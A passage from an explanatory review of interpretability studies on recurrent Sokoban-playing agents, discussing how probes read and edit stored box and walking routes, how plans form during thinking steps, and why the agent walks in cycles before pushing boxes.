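Bush and colleagues built levels in which the agent could choose between a short and a long way of doing the same thing. In the "Agent-Shortcut" levels, all the boxes and targets are in one part of the board, and the agent can walk there by either of two paths. In the "Box-Shortcut" levels, three boxes are already next to targets, and the agent can push the fourth along either of two routes. Without intervention, the agent takes the shorter option. The 200 levels of each type come from only 25 designs, each used in eight orientations.

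To edit the memory, Bush and colleagues added the probe's own weights for the desired answer to the cell state at a square:

$$g' = g + w_k$$

This raises the probe's logit for answer $k$ by $|w_k|^2$, whatever it was before. The full intervention had two parts:

1. On the squares of the short route, they added the weights for "never" at every step of the episode.
2. At the start of the long route, they added the weights for the direction that leads along it. They stopped once the agent had stepped onto that square, or had pushed the box off it.

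An intervention succeeded if the agent then solved the level by the long route. As a control, Bush and colleagues repeated the experiment with random vectors of similar size. The table gives the average success rate over five sets of trained or random vectors, with the standard deviation in brackets.

| Edited layer | Agent routes, trained | Agent routes, random | Box routes, trained | Box routes, random |
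|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 | 94.6% (0.5) | 33.7% (32.7) | 56.2% (1.4) | 31.5% (13.9) |
| Layer 2 | 90.1% (1.9) | 29.8% (36.8) | 72.7% (1.1) | 30.9% (25.8) |
| Layer 3 | 98.8% (0.0) | 27.8% (37.9) | 80.6% (2.4) | 4.1% (5.4) |

Random vectors did surprisingly well in five of the six cases, though their results varied greatly, so some sets must have worked often and others hardly at all. They probably did well because the levels offer only two routes. If a random vector disturbs the memory along the short route enough to keep the agent away, the agent may take the long route because it is the only other one. This could also explain some of the trained vectors' success.

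The clearest result for boxes is in layer 3, where trained vectors worked 80.6% of the time and random ones almost never did. The margin was much smaller in layer 1. Changing box routes also worked best in layer 3, even though the 1×1 probe for them was more accurate in layer 2. So the layer where a direction is easiest to read is not necessarily the one where changing it has the most effect. Layer 3 may have more influence because its output goes straight to the part of the network that chooses the move.

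After four steps with the edits, the probe also showed a new route the long way round, including squares that Bush and colleagues had not edited. This makes it less likely that the edits simply triggered one unusual move. The network seems to have continued the route from the single direction they added.

Further tests varied the strength of the edits. Very weak edits didn't change the plan, and very strong ones worked less often, probably because they produced activations unlike any the network normally has. Adding directions on two or three squares of the long route helped when the edits were weak but hurt when they were strong.

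Bush and colleagues also left out the "never" edits on the short route and kept only the edits that pointed along the long one. Success fell in both types of level, but much more for agent routes, so the high scores there had depended heavily on blocking the short route. They infer that the network plans agent routes differently from box routes, relying more on avoiding particular squares.

### Edits that improve the agent's play

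Any sort of damage might make an agent take a worse route, so Bush and colleagues also tried to make the agent solve levels that it otherwise fails. They built 200 "Cutoff" levels, again from 25 designs. Each level has a corridor with a target at its entrance and a box next to that target. Another box and its own target are at the far end. The agent starts near the first box. If it pushes that box straight onto the target, it earns a quick point but blocks the corridor and can never reach the second box.

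The agent failed all of these levels without thinking steps but solved the vast majority when given enough of them. Bush and colleagues tried two kinds of edit, separately and together, to produce the same effect as the thinking steps. One added a box direction that would move the first box out of the way. The other added only an agent direction on the target at the entrance, as if the agent were going to walk into the corridor.

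Both kinds of edit let the agent solve levels without any thinking steps, but their success depended on the layer. In layer 2, the agent direction was highly successful, while the box direction did no better than random vectors. In layer 3, the box direction worked much better than the agent direction.

The agent edit is more interesting than the box edit, which more or less gives the agent the correct first push. The agent edit contains nothing about the box, so the network has to infer that a box on that target would be in the way. Bush and colleagues suggest that the network detects such conflicts in layer 2 or between layers 2 and 3, and that layer 3 then updates the box routes. That would explain the pattern across layers, but they did not trace such a computation.

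### The FAR.AI probes on hard levels

Taufeeque and colleagues wanted to test the stored plan on levels not designed for the purpose, so they trained and tested their probes on the hard Boxoban levels, which an agent can't usually solve by taking the quickest point available. They left out the first five steps of each episode, when the plan is still forming. They write that Bush and colleagues' probes were evaluated on simple toy levels, but Bush and colleagues used those levels for their interventions and tested the probes on ordinary levels.

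Taufeeque and colleagues' probes receive 192 numbers for each square, made up of the cell state and output of all three layers. The box probe had an F1 score of 86.4%, and the agent probe 72.3%. These scores are not directly comparable with the Cambridge ones because the levels are harder, the agent label is different, and they pooled the results for the separate answers instead of averaging five F1 scores. In both studies, the probes were more accurate for box directions than for agent directions.

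The box probe correctly predicted at least 90% of box moves 50 steps ahead, which is more steps than the median solution to an ordinary level takes. This is less puzzling given that the network stores directions by square, not by time. Once it has settled on a route for the last box, those directions can stay in its memory while the agent deals with the other three, so a push 50 steps away need not be harder to read than one five steps away. The measure also covers only pushes that took place, so unlike F1, it doesn't penalize the probe for predicting pushes that never happened.

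### A more exact edit

When Bush and colleagues add a fixed vector to the memory, they don't take account of what is already there. The edit may be too weak to change the plan at one square and needlessly strong at another. Taufeeque and colleagues instead choose a value $\alpha$ that the logit should reach, and make the smallest change that achieves it. If $h$ is the list of activations and $p$ the probe's weights for the desired direction, the new activations are

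$$h' = h + p\,\frac{\max(0,\ \alpha - h \cdot p)}{|p|^2}$$

The formula moves $h$ along $p$, the direction that raises the logit most for a change of a given size. If the logit is already at least $\alpha$, the maximum is zero and $h$ does not change.

As an example with only two activations, let $h = (1, 2)$, $p = (3, 4)$ and $\alpha = 30$.

1. The present logit is $h \cdot p = 1 \times 3 + 2 \times 4 = 11$, which is 19 short of the goal.
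2. The squared length of $p$ is $3^2 + 4^2 = 25$, so the edit adds $19/25 = 0.76$ times $p$, or $(2.28,\ 3.04)$.
3. The new activations are $h' = (3.28,\ 5.04)$. Their logit is $3.28 \times 3 + 5.04 \times 4 = 30$, as intended.

The Cambridge edit would give $h + p = (4, 6)$ and a logit of 36. If the logit had started at −23, the same edit would have raised it only to 2, while the FAR.AI edit would still have raised it to 30.

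Taufeeque and colleagues also set the logits for the other four answers to zero. Otherwise "up" might reach 30 while "left" was already at 40, and the probe would still output "left". They chose $\alpha$ separately for each probe by trying a range of values and keeping the one that worked best.

### How often the FAR.AI edits worked

For each edit, Taufeeque and colleagues checked whether the agent's behaviour changed in the intended way. Besides the two direction probes, they tested a probe for the box the agent will move next and one for the target it will fill next.

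| Probe | F1 | Average effect | Best-case effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box direction | 86.4% | 49.3% | 82.5% |
| Agent direction | 72.3% | 7.1% | 20.7% |
| Next box | 74.2% | 5.5% | 15.1% |
| Next target | 54.3% | 4.6% | 13.2% |

The average effect is the share of the roughly 24,000 edits that worked. For box directions it is close to half. Taufeeque and colleagues noticed that many failures involved pushes that would have caused an obvious deadlock. For example, the agent would not push a box against a wall if the box later had to come away from the wall to reach its target. They didn't think such refusals should count against the probe, because an agent that uses its plan sensibly might well reject a disastrous step.

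They therefore added the best-case measure. For each of about 8,000 situations, they tried all three directions the box was not already going to take and counted a success if at least one worked without causing an obvious deadlock.

This measure can make the edits look more reliable than they are, because it allows three attempts. If each attempt independently had a 49.3% chance of working, at least one would work 87% of the time, compared with the reported 82.5%. The same calculation for agent directions gives 20%, compared with the reported 20.7%. So three attempts would have produced increases of about this size even if the failures had nothing to do with deadlocks. The deadlock explanation may still be correct, but the best-case figures don't confirm it. The 49.3% average is more relevant to a researcher who wants the agent to push a box in a particular direction.

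Taufeeque and colleagues mention another possible reason for the failures. They edited only the square where the box, target or agent was at the time, so the rest of the memory still contained the old route. The network may have malfunctioned because the edit conflicted with that route. If so, when the agent didn't make a bad push, the network hadn't necessarily evaluated the push and rejected it.

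The FAR.AI study doesn't report a control with random vectors, but the other probes partly serve as one. The next-box edit used a higher $\alpha$ than the box-direction edit (40 instead of 30) but worked only 5.5% of the time, so pushing a logit to a high value isn't enough to control the agent. The next-box probe also had a slightly higher F1 than the agent-direction probe, yet its edit had hardly any effect, so a high F1 doesn't show that the network uses the information to choose moves. The network may not use it, or may also store the information elsewhere and recover from the edit.

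Taufeeque and colleagues report that the agent usually abandons a poor plan once they stop enforcing it. In one nearly empty level, they used the box probe to set the direction of the first four pushes, and the agent followed all four. When they stopped on the fifth step, it switched to a shorter route. The network evidently keeps revising its plan while the agent plays.

### Why the teams disagree about walking routes

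Edits to the agent's direction worked in 90.1% to 98.8% of cases in the Cambridge experiments. In the FAR.AI experiments, they worked in 7.1% of cases, or 20.7% with three attempts. The two results are compatible because the experiments differ in many ways.

The levels are probably the most important difference. In an Agent-Shortcut level, the agent has to walk some distance before it reaches any boxes, and both paths lead to the same place. Taking the longer one adds a few steps but doesn't affect how the agent can solve the level. In a hard Boxoban level, the agent usually walks somewhere to push a particular box from a particular side. An edit that sends it in another direction conflicts with the box plan, which the edit leaves unchanged.

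Taufeeque and colleagues found direct support for this in their own network. They built a level with one box and two equally good paths to it. Without intervention, the agent took three steps to the right, came back, and then went left. When they used the agent probe to mark either path on the first step, the agent followed it without the detour. This is close to the Cambridge result. In levels with more possible routes, the agent probe had less influence, and the box probe guided the agent better. They conclude that the network relies mainly on box directions and secondarily on agent directions. Bush and colleagues had come to a similar view from the mistakes in their decoded maps.

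The edits also differed. Bush and colleagues blocked the whole short route at every step as well as pointing to the long one, and their success with agent routes fell sharply when they stopped blocking the short route. Taufeeque and colleagues changed the direction at only one square, so although their formula is more exact, their intervention did much less to discourage the original route. They state that their method is necessary to see causal effects on the hard levels. But they report success rates there only for their own edit, so we can't tell how well Bush and colleagues' combination would have done.

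The difference in labels may also have contributed, since Bush and colleagues found that the agent's departure is harder to read than its arrival. But it was only moderately harder, which seems too little to explain a gap of more than 80 points.

The evidence is strongest for box routes, which researchers could read and change both on specially built levels and on hard ones. The agent's walking directions can influence its play when there are no boxes to consider, but on hard levels they seem to follow from the box plan.

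## How the plan changes before the first moves

A probe can read the network's memory after any tick, so researchers can watch a route form before the agent has moved. Bush and colleagues did this for the start of an episode, using their 1×1 box probes on the Cambridge agent. They drew the decoded arrows for either every tick of the first two steps or the last tick of each of the first six steps.

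The paper describes five patterns in these pictures. The network extends routes forward from boxes, extends them backward from targets, and sometimes extends several routes at once. It also replaces a route with a longer one when the first can't work, and it redirects a box when two are heading for the same target.

Bush and colleagues identified these patterns by eye. They give five detailed examples of each, all on levels they built by hand to make the arrows easy to follow. They left out the agent's walking routes because these often cross themselves, which makes it hard to tell why the network has added a particular square. The examples come from all three layers, but nobody counted how often each pattern occurs on ordinary levels.

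### Routes that grow from both ends

Imagine a row with a box on square 1 and a target on square 6. If the network extends the route forward, the probe first detects an arrow on square 1, then on square 2, and so on. If the network extends the route backward, the first arrow appears on square 5, pointing at the target, and the route grows back towards the box. Until the route reaches the box, the arrows show how some box will reach the target but not which box.

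One of the Cambridge examples combines the two. A route grows forward from the bottom-right box until it meets another piece of route, which has been growing backward from the top-right target. In a different level, a route grows backward from the lower-right target and reaches a box by the fifth tick, before the agent has chosen its second move. (The main text and the caption of the paper's first figure disagree about which panel shows forward extension and which backward, but the appendix has separate examples of each.)

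Growing a route from both ends saves time. If each end grew by one square per tick, a ten-push route would take ten ticks to grow from one end but five from both. Bush and colleagues compare this to bidirectional search, which searches from the start and from the goal until the two searches meet. They note that Sokoban suits this method unusually well because the boxes and targets are obvious places to begin.

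In a conventional program, splitting a search in two saves computation mainly by reducing the number of sequences to consider. With three options at every step, there are $3^{10} = 59{,}049$ sequences of ten steps, but two searches of five steps each involve $2 \times 3^5 = 486$. This may not apply to the network, because the probe gives one arrow per square and the pictures show a few routes getting longer, not thousands of alternatives.

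The network can also extend several routes on the same tick. In one example, routes grow backward together from the two topmost targets on the second tick. Standard planning programs extend one position at a time, so Bush and colleagues regard this as a distinctive feature of what the network has learned. But we would also expect this from a convolutional network, where weights that can extend one route will tend to extend others at the same time. Taufeeque and colleagues later found weights in the FAR.AI agent that extend routes in both directions.

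### A route that the network drops

In another example, the upper-left box has a short route to the central target, down into a corridor and then right. The level below is a simplified version of the trap in the level that Bush and colleagues used.

```
#########
#  @    #
#  $    #
### ##  #
#    .  #
#########
```

The shortest route for the box is two squares down and two squares right. The agent can push the box down, but it can't then push it right, because the box blocks the only path to its own left side. A longer route works, going three squares right, two down through the wider gap, and one left.

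In the Cambridge example, the plan develops as follows:

1. After the first tick, the arrows lead the upper-left box down into the corridor and along it to the central target. Counted in squares, this route is short.
2. The route has the same flaw as the one above, since the agent could not get to the left of the box. The box would also cut the agent off from another box and target at the lower left.
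3. Over the next few ticks, the arrows through the corridor disappear and a longer route for the same box takes their place. It avoids the corridor and allows the agent to solve the level.

All of this happens within the first six ticks. Bush and colleagues write that the agent "realizes" that its plan would fail. The pictures show only that the arrows change, and that the new route works where the old one didn't. The network may have detected the flaw in the route, or it may have started with a crude route and corrected it as information arrived from other parts of the board. Whether such a correction counts as evaluating a plan depends on how "evaluating" is defined.

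In all five examples of this pattern, the shorter route includes a push that the agent can't make, usually because it can't reach the square behind the box. The examples therefore all show the same kind of mistake, which the network could perhaps learn to recognize from the walls around a corridor.

### Two boxes with the same target

The network also changes which box goes to which target. In one level, the arrows for the first three ticks lead both the upper-left and lower-left boxes to the leftmost target. The upper-left box can't reach any other target, so the level becomes unsolvable if the agent puts the lower-left box there. On the fourth and fifth ticks, the network reroutes the lower-left box to a target at the top right.

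This is more impressive than dropping a blocked route, because each of the two original routes is possible on its own. They conflict because a target can hold only one box. Only one of these boxes has an alternative, so the correction must somehow take both into account.

The FAR.AI agent doesn't always succeed. Taufeeque and colleagues found a level in the medium training set where it keeps trying to put two boxes on the same target. It pushes one box on, removes it, pushes the other on, and repeats this indefinitely. They compare this to Sussman's anomaly, a classic problem for planners that work on one goal at a time, where achieving one goal undoes another. They report that such failures are rare and that the agent can usually handle boxes that depend on each other.

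### Accuracy during thinking steps

To measure how the plan changes before the first move, Bush and colleagues made the Cambridge agent wait for five steps at the start of 1,000 episodes. This gave the network 15 extra ticks while the board stayed the same. After each tick, they used the 1×1 probes to predict the agent's later moves and the boxes' later pushes, and calculated the macro F1. The macro F1 rose over the 15 ticks for both predictions in all three layers.

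*Interpreting planning in model-free RL* uses this result to argue that the network doesn't just look up a remembered sequence of actions. A plan that the network builds in stages should become more accurate with time, which a lookup would not necessarily do.

Taufeeque and colleagues found the same trend in the FAR.AI agent. The F1 of their box-direction probe started low and rose quickly over the thinking steps, and it also improved across the three ticks within a step. They measured the length of the plan in two ways, by adding up the lengths of the unbroken chains of arrows that start at a box and by counting every square with an arrow. Both measures increased. Only the count of squares includes routes that are growing backward from a target and have not yet reached a box.

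F1 measures how closely the plan matches what the agent later does, so a rise in F1 shows that the stored plan is getting closer to the agent's eventual behaviour. The probe gets a perfect score even if the agent ruins the level, as long as it does so exactly as the arrows predict. Both groups describe these changes as improvements in the plan, and the evidence for that is the earlier finding that both agents solve more levels after waiting.

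Part of the rise could also come from how the probes were trained. Taufeeque and colleagues left the first five steps of each episode out of their training data, so their probe wasn't trained on the kind of early state it was applied to here. Bush and colleagues included early steps, but trained their probes only on states after the third tick. Their training episodes lasted about 36 steps on average, so the first five steps made up about 14% of the data. If the network stores an early plan in a slightly different form, these probes would underestimate it. Training a separate probe for each tick would show how much this matters. Probe training probably doesn't explain the whole rise, since the arrows from the earliest ticks already form sensible pieces of route.

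### Longer corridors take more thinking steps

A gradual rise in F1 would also fit the settling explanation discussed earlier. Another experiment by Bush and colleagues helps distinguish the two explanations because it varied how far a route had to extend before the agent could avoid a mistake.

As in the Cutoff levels, pushing the nearby box straight onto the target at the entrance to a corridor seals off another box and target at the far end. Each corridor length had 80 levels, and the agent took between zero and five thinking steps. The table shows how many thinking steps it needed to solve at least half of the levels at each length.

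| Corridor length in squares | Thinking steps needed |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0 |
| 6 | 1 |
| 10 | 2 |
| 14 | 3 |

(The paper's text gives the second length as 4 when it reports this result, but the set contained no corridors of that length.)

Every four extra squares of corridor add about one thinking step, or three ticks, which is further evidence against a fixed settling time. Whatever has to travel along the corridor covers a little over one square per tick. This estimate is rough because the agent can only wait for whole steps, but it is well below the limit set by the network's kernels, which can pass information nine squares per step. At that speed, corridors of 2 and 6 squares would need no thinking steps, and those of 10 and 14 squares would need only one.

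The decoded plans suggest that the information travelling along the corridor is a walking route. Bush and colleagues show five levels with 14-square corridors. The agent fails all of them without thinking steps and solves all of them with five thinking steps. After the first step, the plan is still to push the nearby box onto the target. Meanwhile, a walking route grows backward from the box at the far end of the corridor. When the route reaches the target at the entrance, the plan changes to pushing the nearby box out of the way.

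This also helps explain the earlier result that adding a single agent direction at the corridor entrance could replace the thinking steps in the Cutoff levels. Without that edit, the network would have reached this part of the route only after extending the path through the whole corridor. The five decoded examples are again a selection, but the edits and the results in the table both fit this account.

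The experiment is evidence that the network builds some routes gradually and that the agent can avoid a mistake once a route is long enough. It doesn't show that the network compares the finished route with others, because a fixed rule that extends paths and changes any push that would block them could produce the same results.

### Plans and thinking time early in training

Bush and colleagues also used the copies of the Cambridge agent they saved during the first 50 million steps of training. For each copy, they trained probes on 1,000 episodes of its own play and tested them on 500 others.

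Copies of the agent with higher F1 scores also solved more extra medium levels after five thinking steps, and this relationship held for all three layers. The F1 scores were still somewhat lower at 50 million steps than in the finished agent, so the network kept refining what it stored.

Bush and colleagues also measured how much each copy's F1 rose between the first and fifteenth ticks of the wait. Copies with a larger rise, meaning their plans changed more towards their later behaviour, tended to solve more extra levels. This links the benefit to what happens during the wait, not just to how readable the plan is in general.

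Neither correlation establishes that the stored plans cause the benefit, because all the copies come from a single training run and many abilities improve together early in training. For instance, the agent was also learning to avoid deadlocks and to push boxes onto targets, and either skill could affect both measurements. Early in training, the agent wanders and is hard to predict, so a probe's F1 may rise simply because the agent's play becomes more orderly. The agent is also likely to fail most medium levels at that stage, however long it waits, because it can't yet carry out a solution.

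Another weakness is that the count of extra levels includes those that a copy solves only after waiting, but doesn't subtract those that it solves only without waiting. In the finished FAR.AI agent, counting only the gains from six thinking steps would overstate the benefit by almost half. If some of the Cambridge copies were more erratic than others, waiting could have changed more of their results in both directions, but the count would have included only the gains.

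The correlation would be more convincing if it held among copies from different training runs that played equally well without thinking steps. A direct test would be to stop an early copy from updating its box directions during those steps, without changing how the rest of its memory works, and see whether it still solved the extra levels.

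## Why the agent walks in circles early in a level

The experiments so far gave the network extra time by holding the game still, but the FAR.AI agent also seems to create extra time for itself. In some levels, it walks around for several steps without moving a box, returns to where it was, and then starts to push. Garriga-Alonso, Taufeeque and Gleave (2024) call this "pacing" in *Planning behavior in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, which is from the same FAR.AI project as the waiting experiments. They propose that pacing gives the network time to work out a plan before the agent makes a push it can't undo.

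The behaviour appears in a level that the agent solves with or without thinking steps. Without them, the agent moves down, up, down, up and down before it touches anything, then solves the level without a mistake. With six thinking steps, it goes straight to the first box and plays the same solution, so the walk seems to have done nothing except let time pass.

Unlike the Cambridge agent, the FAR.AI agent has no action for standing still, so it can only delay by walking or bumping into a wall. A four-step cycle gives the network 12 ticks, the same as four thinking steps. The picture changes slightly as the agent walks, but the boxes, walls and targets stay in place, so the network should be able to keep working on the box routes.

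### What a cycle costs

It is puzzling that training didn't remove this behaviour, because every step reduces the agent's reward. The FAR.AI group subtracted 0.1 points per step, whereas Guez and colleagues (2019) give the penalty as 0.01. In the FAR.AI set-up, the agent therefore loses 0.4 points on a four-step cycle, or 4% of the 10-point bonus for finishing a level. With the 2019 penalty, it would lose 0.04 points, or 0.4%.

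Because of discounting, the delay lowers the agent's return more than the step penalties do. For a bonus 30 steps away, four extra steps reduce the present value from 4.01 points to 3.55, a loss of 0.46.

On the other hand, an agent that ruins a level loses the bonus and keeps paying for steps until time runs out. To see when a cycle is worthwhile, suppose that the agent needs 30 steps to solve a level without the cycle and 34 with it, and that a failed level lasts 100 steps. Counting only the bonus and the step penalties, with discounting, the returns are:

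- 2.01 for solving the level without a cycle
- 1.40 for solving it with a cycle
- −3.17 for failing

If $p$ is the chance of solving the level without the cycle and $p'$ the chance with it, the cycle breaks even when

$$\frac{p'}{p} = \frac{2.01 + 3.17}{1.40 + 3.17} \approx 1.13$$

So the cycle has to raise the chance of success by about 13% of its original value, for example from 50% to 57%. The required increase is still about 13% when the step penalty is ten times larger, at 0.01, because the larger penalty makes both failing and waiting worse.

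This calculation suggests that pacing on every level would be a bad policy, though it leaves out the points for placing boxes and the possibility that a cycle leads to a shorter solution. If the agent already has more than about an 88% chance of solving a level, even raising that chance to 100% would not make up for a four-step cycle. By the end of training, the agent solved nearly all levels of the kind it trained on. We would therefore expect training to preserve pacing only if the agent mostly did it on the few levels where its plan was likely to fail.

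Garriga-Alonso and colleagues speculate that the agent gradually learned when to pace during training, which could be one reason forced thinking steps came to help it less on medium levels. If so, copies of the agent from later in training should pace less on easy levels but still pace on difficult ones.

### When the agent paces

On the medium validation levels, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues recorded 13,702 cycles, after merging any that overlapped. If these come from all 50,000 levels in the set, there were about 27 cycles per 100 levels. Most began within the first five steps.

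The early timing of the cycles fits the hypothesis, since extra time is most useful before the agent has pushed any boxes, when the network has also had the least time to plan. But cycles might come early for other reasons. Later in a level, the agent spends many of its steps pushing boxes, and it usually can't return to an earlier state after a push. A network with a half-formed plan might also wander until the plan settles, even if training never rewarded wandering.

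Garriga-Alonso and colleagues next compared the network's plan during cycles with its plan at other times, using the F1 score of the box-direction probe and the number of squares with a predicted push. Because plans tend to improve as an episode goes on, they paired each step in a cycle with a non-cycle step at the same point in a random episode.

| | In cycles | Outside cycles, at the same time step |
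|---|---|---|
| F1 at the start of the cycle, hard levels | 51.1% (±1.5) | 68.1% (±1.5) |
| Change in F1 per step, hard levels | +0.96 points (±0.15) | +0.60 points (±0.15) |
| Change in F1 per step, medium levels | +1.40 points (±0.06) | +0.84 points (±0.04) |
| Growth of plan per step, hard levels | 2.03 squares | 1.37 squares |

The first row is good evidence that pacing is selective. When the agent begins a cycle, its stored plan predicts what it will do much less accurately than usual for that point in a level. Harder levels could contribute to this difference, since they may lead to both poorer plans and more cycles, but the hypothesis also predicts pacing on harder levels.

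The other rows are weaker evidence than they look. In their later study of the network's channels, Taufeeque and colleagues cite the faster change in the plan as a sign that the policy seeks extra computation when it needs it. But a poor plan has more room to improve, and the comparison matched only the time step, not plan quality. On hard levels, F1 is 48.9 points short of perfect at the start of a cycle and 31.9 points short outside cycles. Improvements of 0.96 and 0.60 points close 2.0% and 1.9% of those gaps, respectively. If plans always improve in proportion to how much is wrong with them, that would explain nearly all of the difference.

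Another problem with comparing plan lengths is that a square drops out of the plan when the agent pushes a box off it for the last time. This can happen in the comparison steps but not in a cycle, where no box moves. If one in three comparison steps removed a square this way, that would account for half of the difference in growth.

The network gets three ticks per step whether the agent is walking in a circle or pushing a box, so the hypothesis doesn't require plans to improve faster during a cycle. The advantage of a cycle is that the agent gets these ticks without committing itself to anything. Testing whether plans change differently during cycles than at other times would require comparing steps that began with equally good plans.

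The same figures suggest that the agent doesn't wait until its plan is as good as usual. Over a four-step cycle on a hard level, average F1 would rise from 51.1% to about 55%, while the comparison plans would rise from 68.1% to about 70.5%. Either the agent settles for a modest improvement, or the plan improves a lot in some cycles and hardly changes in others. Garriga-Alonso and colleagues found that the changes inside and outside cycles overlap. They infer that some cycles may be accidental, since the plan improves no more in them than elsewhere.

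### Replacing the cycles with thinking time

If the agent paces because the network needs time, it should pace less when it gets that time in another way. Garriga-Alonso and colleagues tested this by adding thinking steps at the start of medium levels and counting the cycles in the agent's first five steps. Six thinking steps removed about 75% of them. (They also found pacing in the smaller DRC(1,1), where thinking steps removed about 60% of the early cycles.)

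This is stronger evidence than the comparison of plans because the researchers changed the amount of computation on the same levels, so differences in difficulty can't explain the result. The remaining quarter of the cycles may be accidental, or may come from levels where six thinking steps weren't enough.

In a second test, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues replaced individual cycles. When the agent was about to start a cycle of $N$ steps, they made it take $N$ thinking steps instead. They then compared its next moves with those it had originally made after the cycle.

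In at least 60% of levels, the agent followed the same path for at least 30 steps, which is often most of a level, whether it had first walked in a circle or stood still. In these levels, its later moves didn't depend on anything from the walk itself, such as a view of the board with the player on a different square.

In the other levels, the agent's path changed within the next 30 steps. Since a single different move counts as a change, some of these paths may have been equally good. Others may have changed because the walk put different information into the network's memory than standing still would have.

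Garriga-Alonso and colleagues also report that in 82.39% of cases, the agent didn't start a new cycle in the $N$ steps after the thinking time. In *Pacing Outside the Box*, a summary on FAR.AI's website, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) make the stronger claim that 82.39% of cycles disappeared, and that this "confirms that the network uses these cycles to formulate a plan."

The measurement doesn't fully support that conclusion. For a two-step cycle, the agent only had to avoid starting another cycle for two steps, and it might have started one on the third. We would also need to know how often the agent starts a second cycle soon after an ordinary one. If it rarely does, the 82.39% figure may reflect how it behaves after any pause. The 60% figure for identical paths is more informative because it covers a much longer stretch of play.

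Neither replacement test shows what the network computes during the extra time. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Pacing Outside the Box* asked whether the network was really planning, or only extracting more complex features from the board, as a deeper network without memory could. The agent might stop pacing in either case, so the tests can't distinguish the two. The evidence for planning comes from the probes and the edits to the network's memory.

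### Training with a cheaper way to wait

The replacement tests use a network that has already learned to pace. To find out whether the reward affects how an agent waits, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues trained new networks with an extra action, a no-op, which leaves the player where it is. The penalty for an ordinary move was still 0.1 points, while the penalty for a no-op was 0.05, 0.07, 0.09 or 0.1. They trained three networks for each no-op penalty, which differed only in their random seed. Training lasted 800 million steps.

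If the agent walks in circles only because it needs time, it should replace the walking with no-ops when they carry a smaller penalty. The total time it spends waiting shouldn't change much, since waiting still reduces its reward and delays the bonus. If walking in circles were useful in itself, a no-op with a small penalty should have had little effect on the walking.

The results fit the second prediction. As the penalty for no-ops shrank, the networks used more of them. The total number of cycle steps, which includes the no-ops, stayed roughly constant or fell slightly. So the networks used no-ops to wait during many of the steps they would otherwise have spent walking in circles.

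The total waiting time stayed constant, which is easier to explain if it depends mainly on how long the network needs to find a plan. A network that had merely learned to prefer actions with smaller penalties would also choose more no-ops as their penalty fell, but we would expect it to wait longer overall. It is still slightly surprising that the total didn't rise at all, because a smaller penalty should make waiting worthwhile on a few more levels.

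The share of medium levels that the networks solved fell from 70% to 60% across the experiment, a sizeable difference, although Garriga-Alonso and colleagues describe the performance as similar. The original agent was already above 66% after 500 million steps, so 60% is low for a network trained for 800 million. A weaker network may need a different amount of time to plan, or may more often act before its plan is ready, and either could affect the total.

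The count also leaves out all cycles after the agent has placed its last box. Garriga-Alonso and colleagues excluded these because, once the level is locked, the agent walks in circles until time runs out, so including them would have made the results depend heavily on the time limit. This choice is sensible, but it means the experiment covers only some of the agent's cycles.

The excluded cycles occur when a level can no longer be solved, so further computation can't help. The agent may therefore walk in circles whenever no push looks worthwhile, either because its plan is unfinished or because there is nothing left to achieve. Circling early in a level would still give the network time to compute, but the agent wouldn't need a separate skill to get that time.

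### In what sense the pacing is deliberate

Garriga-Alonso and colleagues conclude that most cycles are deliberate and a small fraction accidental. "Deliberate" usually implies knowing that one is waiting and having a reason for it. The evidence supports only the weaker claim that the agent tends to circle when its plan is poor and stops when it gets planning time some other way. The retraining experiment also shows that the form of the waiting depends on the penalty for each action during training.

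Garriga-Alonso and colleagues trained a probe to predict, from the network's activations, whether the agent was currently in a cycle. The probe reached an F1 score of 31.0%. Always predicting "yes" would score 12.8%, which implies that the agent was in a cycle on about 7% of the steps. They consider 31.0% not much better than that, and conclude that the network probably doesn't represent whether the agent is in a cycle.

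The probe may have had little chance of finding such a representation. Its training data left out the first five steps of each episode, when most cycles on medium levels begin, so many of the cycles in the data may have been the later kind, including those in lost levels. Whether the agent is in a cycle also depends on whether it will return to an earlier state, which may not be settled when the walk begins.

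The agent could pace for a reason even if the network doesn't represent that it is pacing. At each step, the agent might push a box only if the stored plan supports the push strongly enough, and otherwise move to a free square. A few such moves would often bring it back to where it started. The network would only need to store how ready the plan is, so a probe for whether the agent is about to start pushing might reveal more than a probe for cycles.

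Some cycles come from indecision and have little to do with solving a hard problem. One example is the agent's detour in the level with one box and two equally good paths. More time to think might have prevented the detour, but the detour didn't help the agent, since either path would have worked.

The replacement tests and the retraining experiment give the most direct evidence about why the agent walks in circles. They show that extra computation makes many cycles unnecessary, and that networks use a way to wait that carries a smaller penalty if they have one. They don't measure how many levels the agent solves because it paced. To measure that, one could prevent the agent from completing cycles, for instance by forcing it to skip to the move it would have made after the cycle. If the hypothesis is right, the agent should then make more levels unsolvable, and giving it as many thinking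 steps as the cycle had moves should bring that number back down.

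## How the weights build and prune a plan

The FAR.AI agent stores a route as a chain of neighbouring squares with high values in its path channels. Each path channel stands for one direction, and a high value on a square means a box, or the agent, will leave the square in that direction. Probes showed that these routes grow, disappear and change course, but did not show which computations cause the changes. *Interpreting learned search* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) looked for those computations in the network's weights.

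Taufeeque and colleagues report that some kernels use the board input to start short pieces of path beside boxes, targets and the agent. Other kernels lengthen these pieces and turn them around corners. Negative values stop a path at an obstacle and can then erase it. When two directions conflict on a square, the stronger one suppresses the weaker. The evidence is weaker for how paths are started and lengthened, because it comes mostly from inspecting weights. For erasing and suppressing paths, the researchers also changed the network to see whether the effect went away.

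### Choosing which weights to read

The three recurrent layers contain nearly 50,000 kernels of nine weights each, too many to study one by one. For each gate, Taufeeque and colleagues ranked the input channels by the largest amount each adds on any square of the board, then drew the kernels of the most influential channels.

They also checked which parts of the memory unit they could ignore, by replacing a part's values with their average over many episodes. Doing this to the forget gate $f$ at the first tick of every step lowered performance by only 2.66%, and doing it to the cell state $c$ lowered it by 21.28%. With any of the other gates, or the output $h$, the network no longer solved a single level. They therefore treated what remains of the old cell state as a constant $\mu$:

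$$h \approx o \odot \tanh(i \odot j + \mu)$$

Under this approximation, a path lasts from one tick to the next because kernels read it from the previous output and write it again, while the cell state does little to preserve it. A 21% loss is not negligible, so the approximation probably misses something that matters on some Sokoban levels.

Two quirks make the kernels harder to read. Many channels store their map of the board shifted by a square or two, which Taufeeque and colleagues corrected for. Some also mark a planned move with a negative number, so erasing a path in those channels would take a positive number.

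### Starting at boxes, targets and the agent

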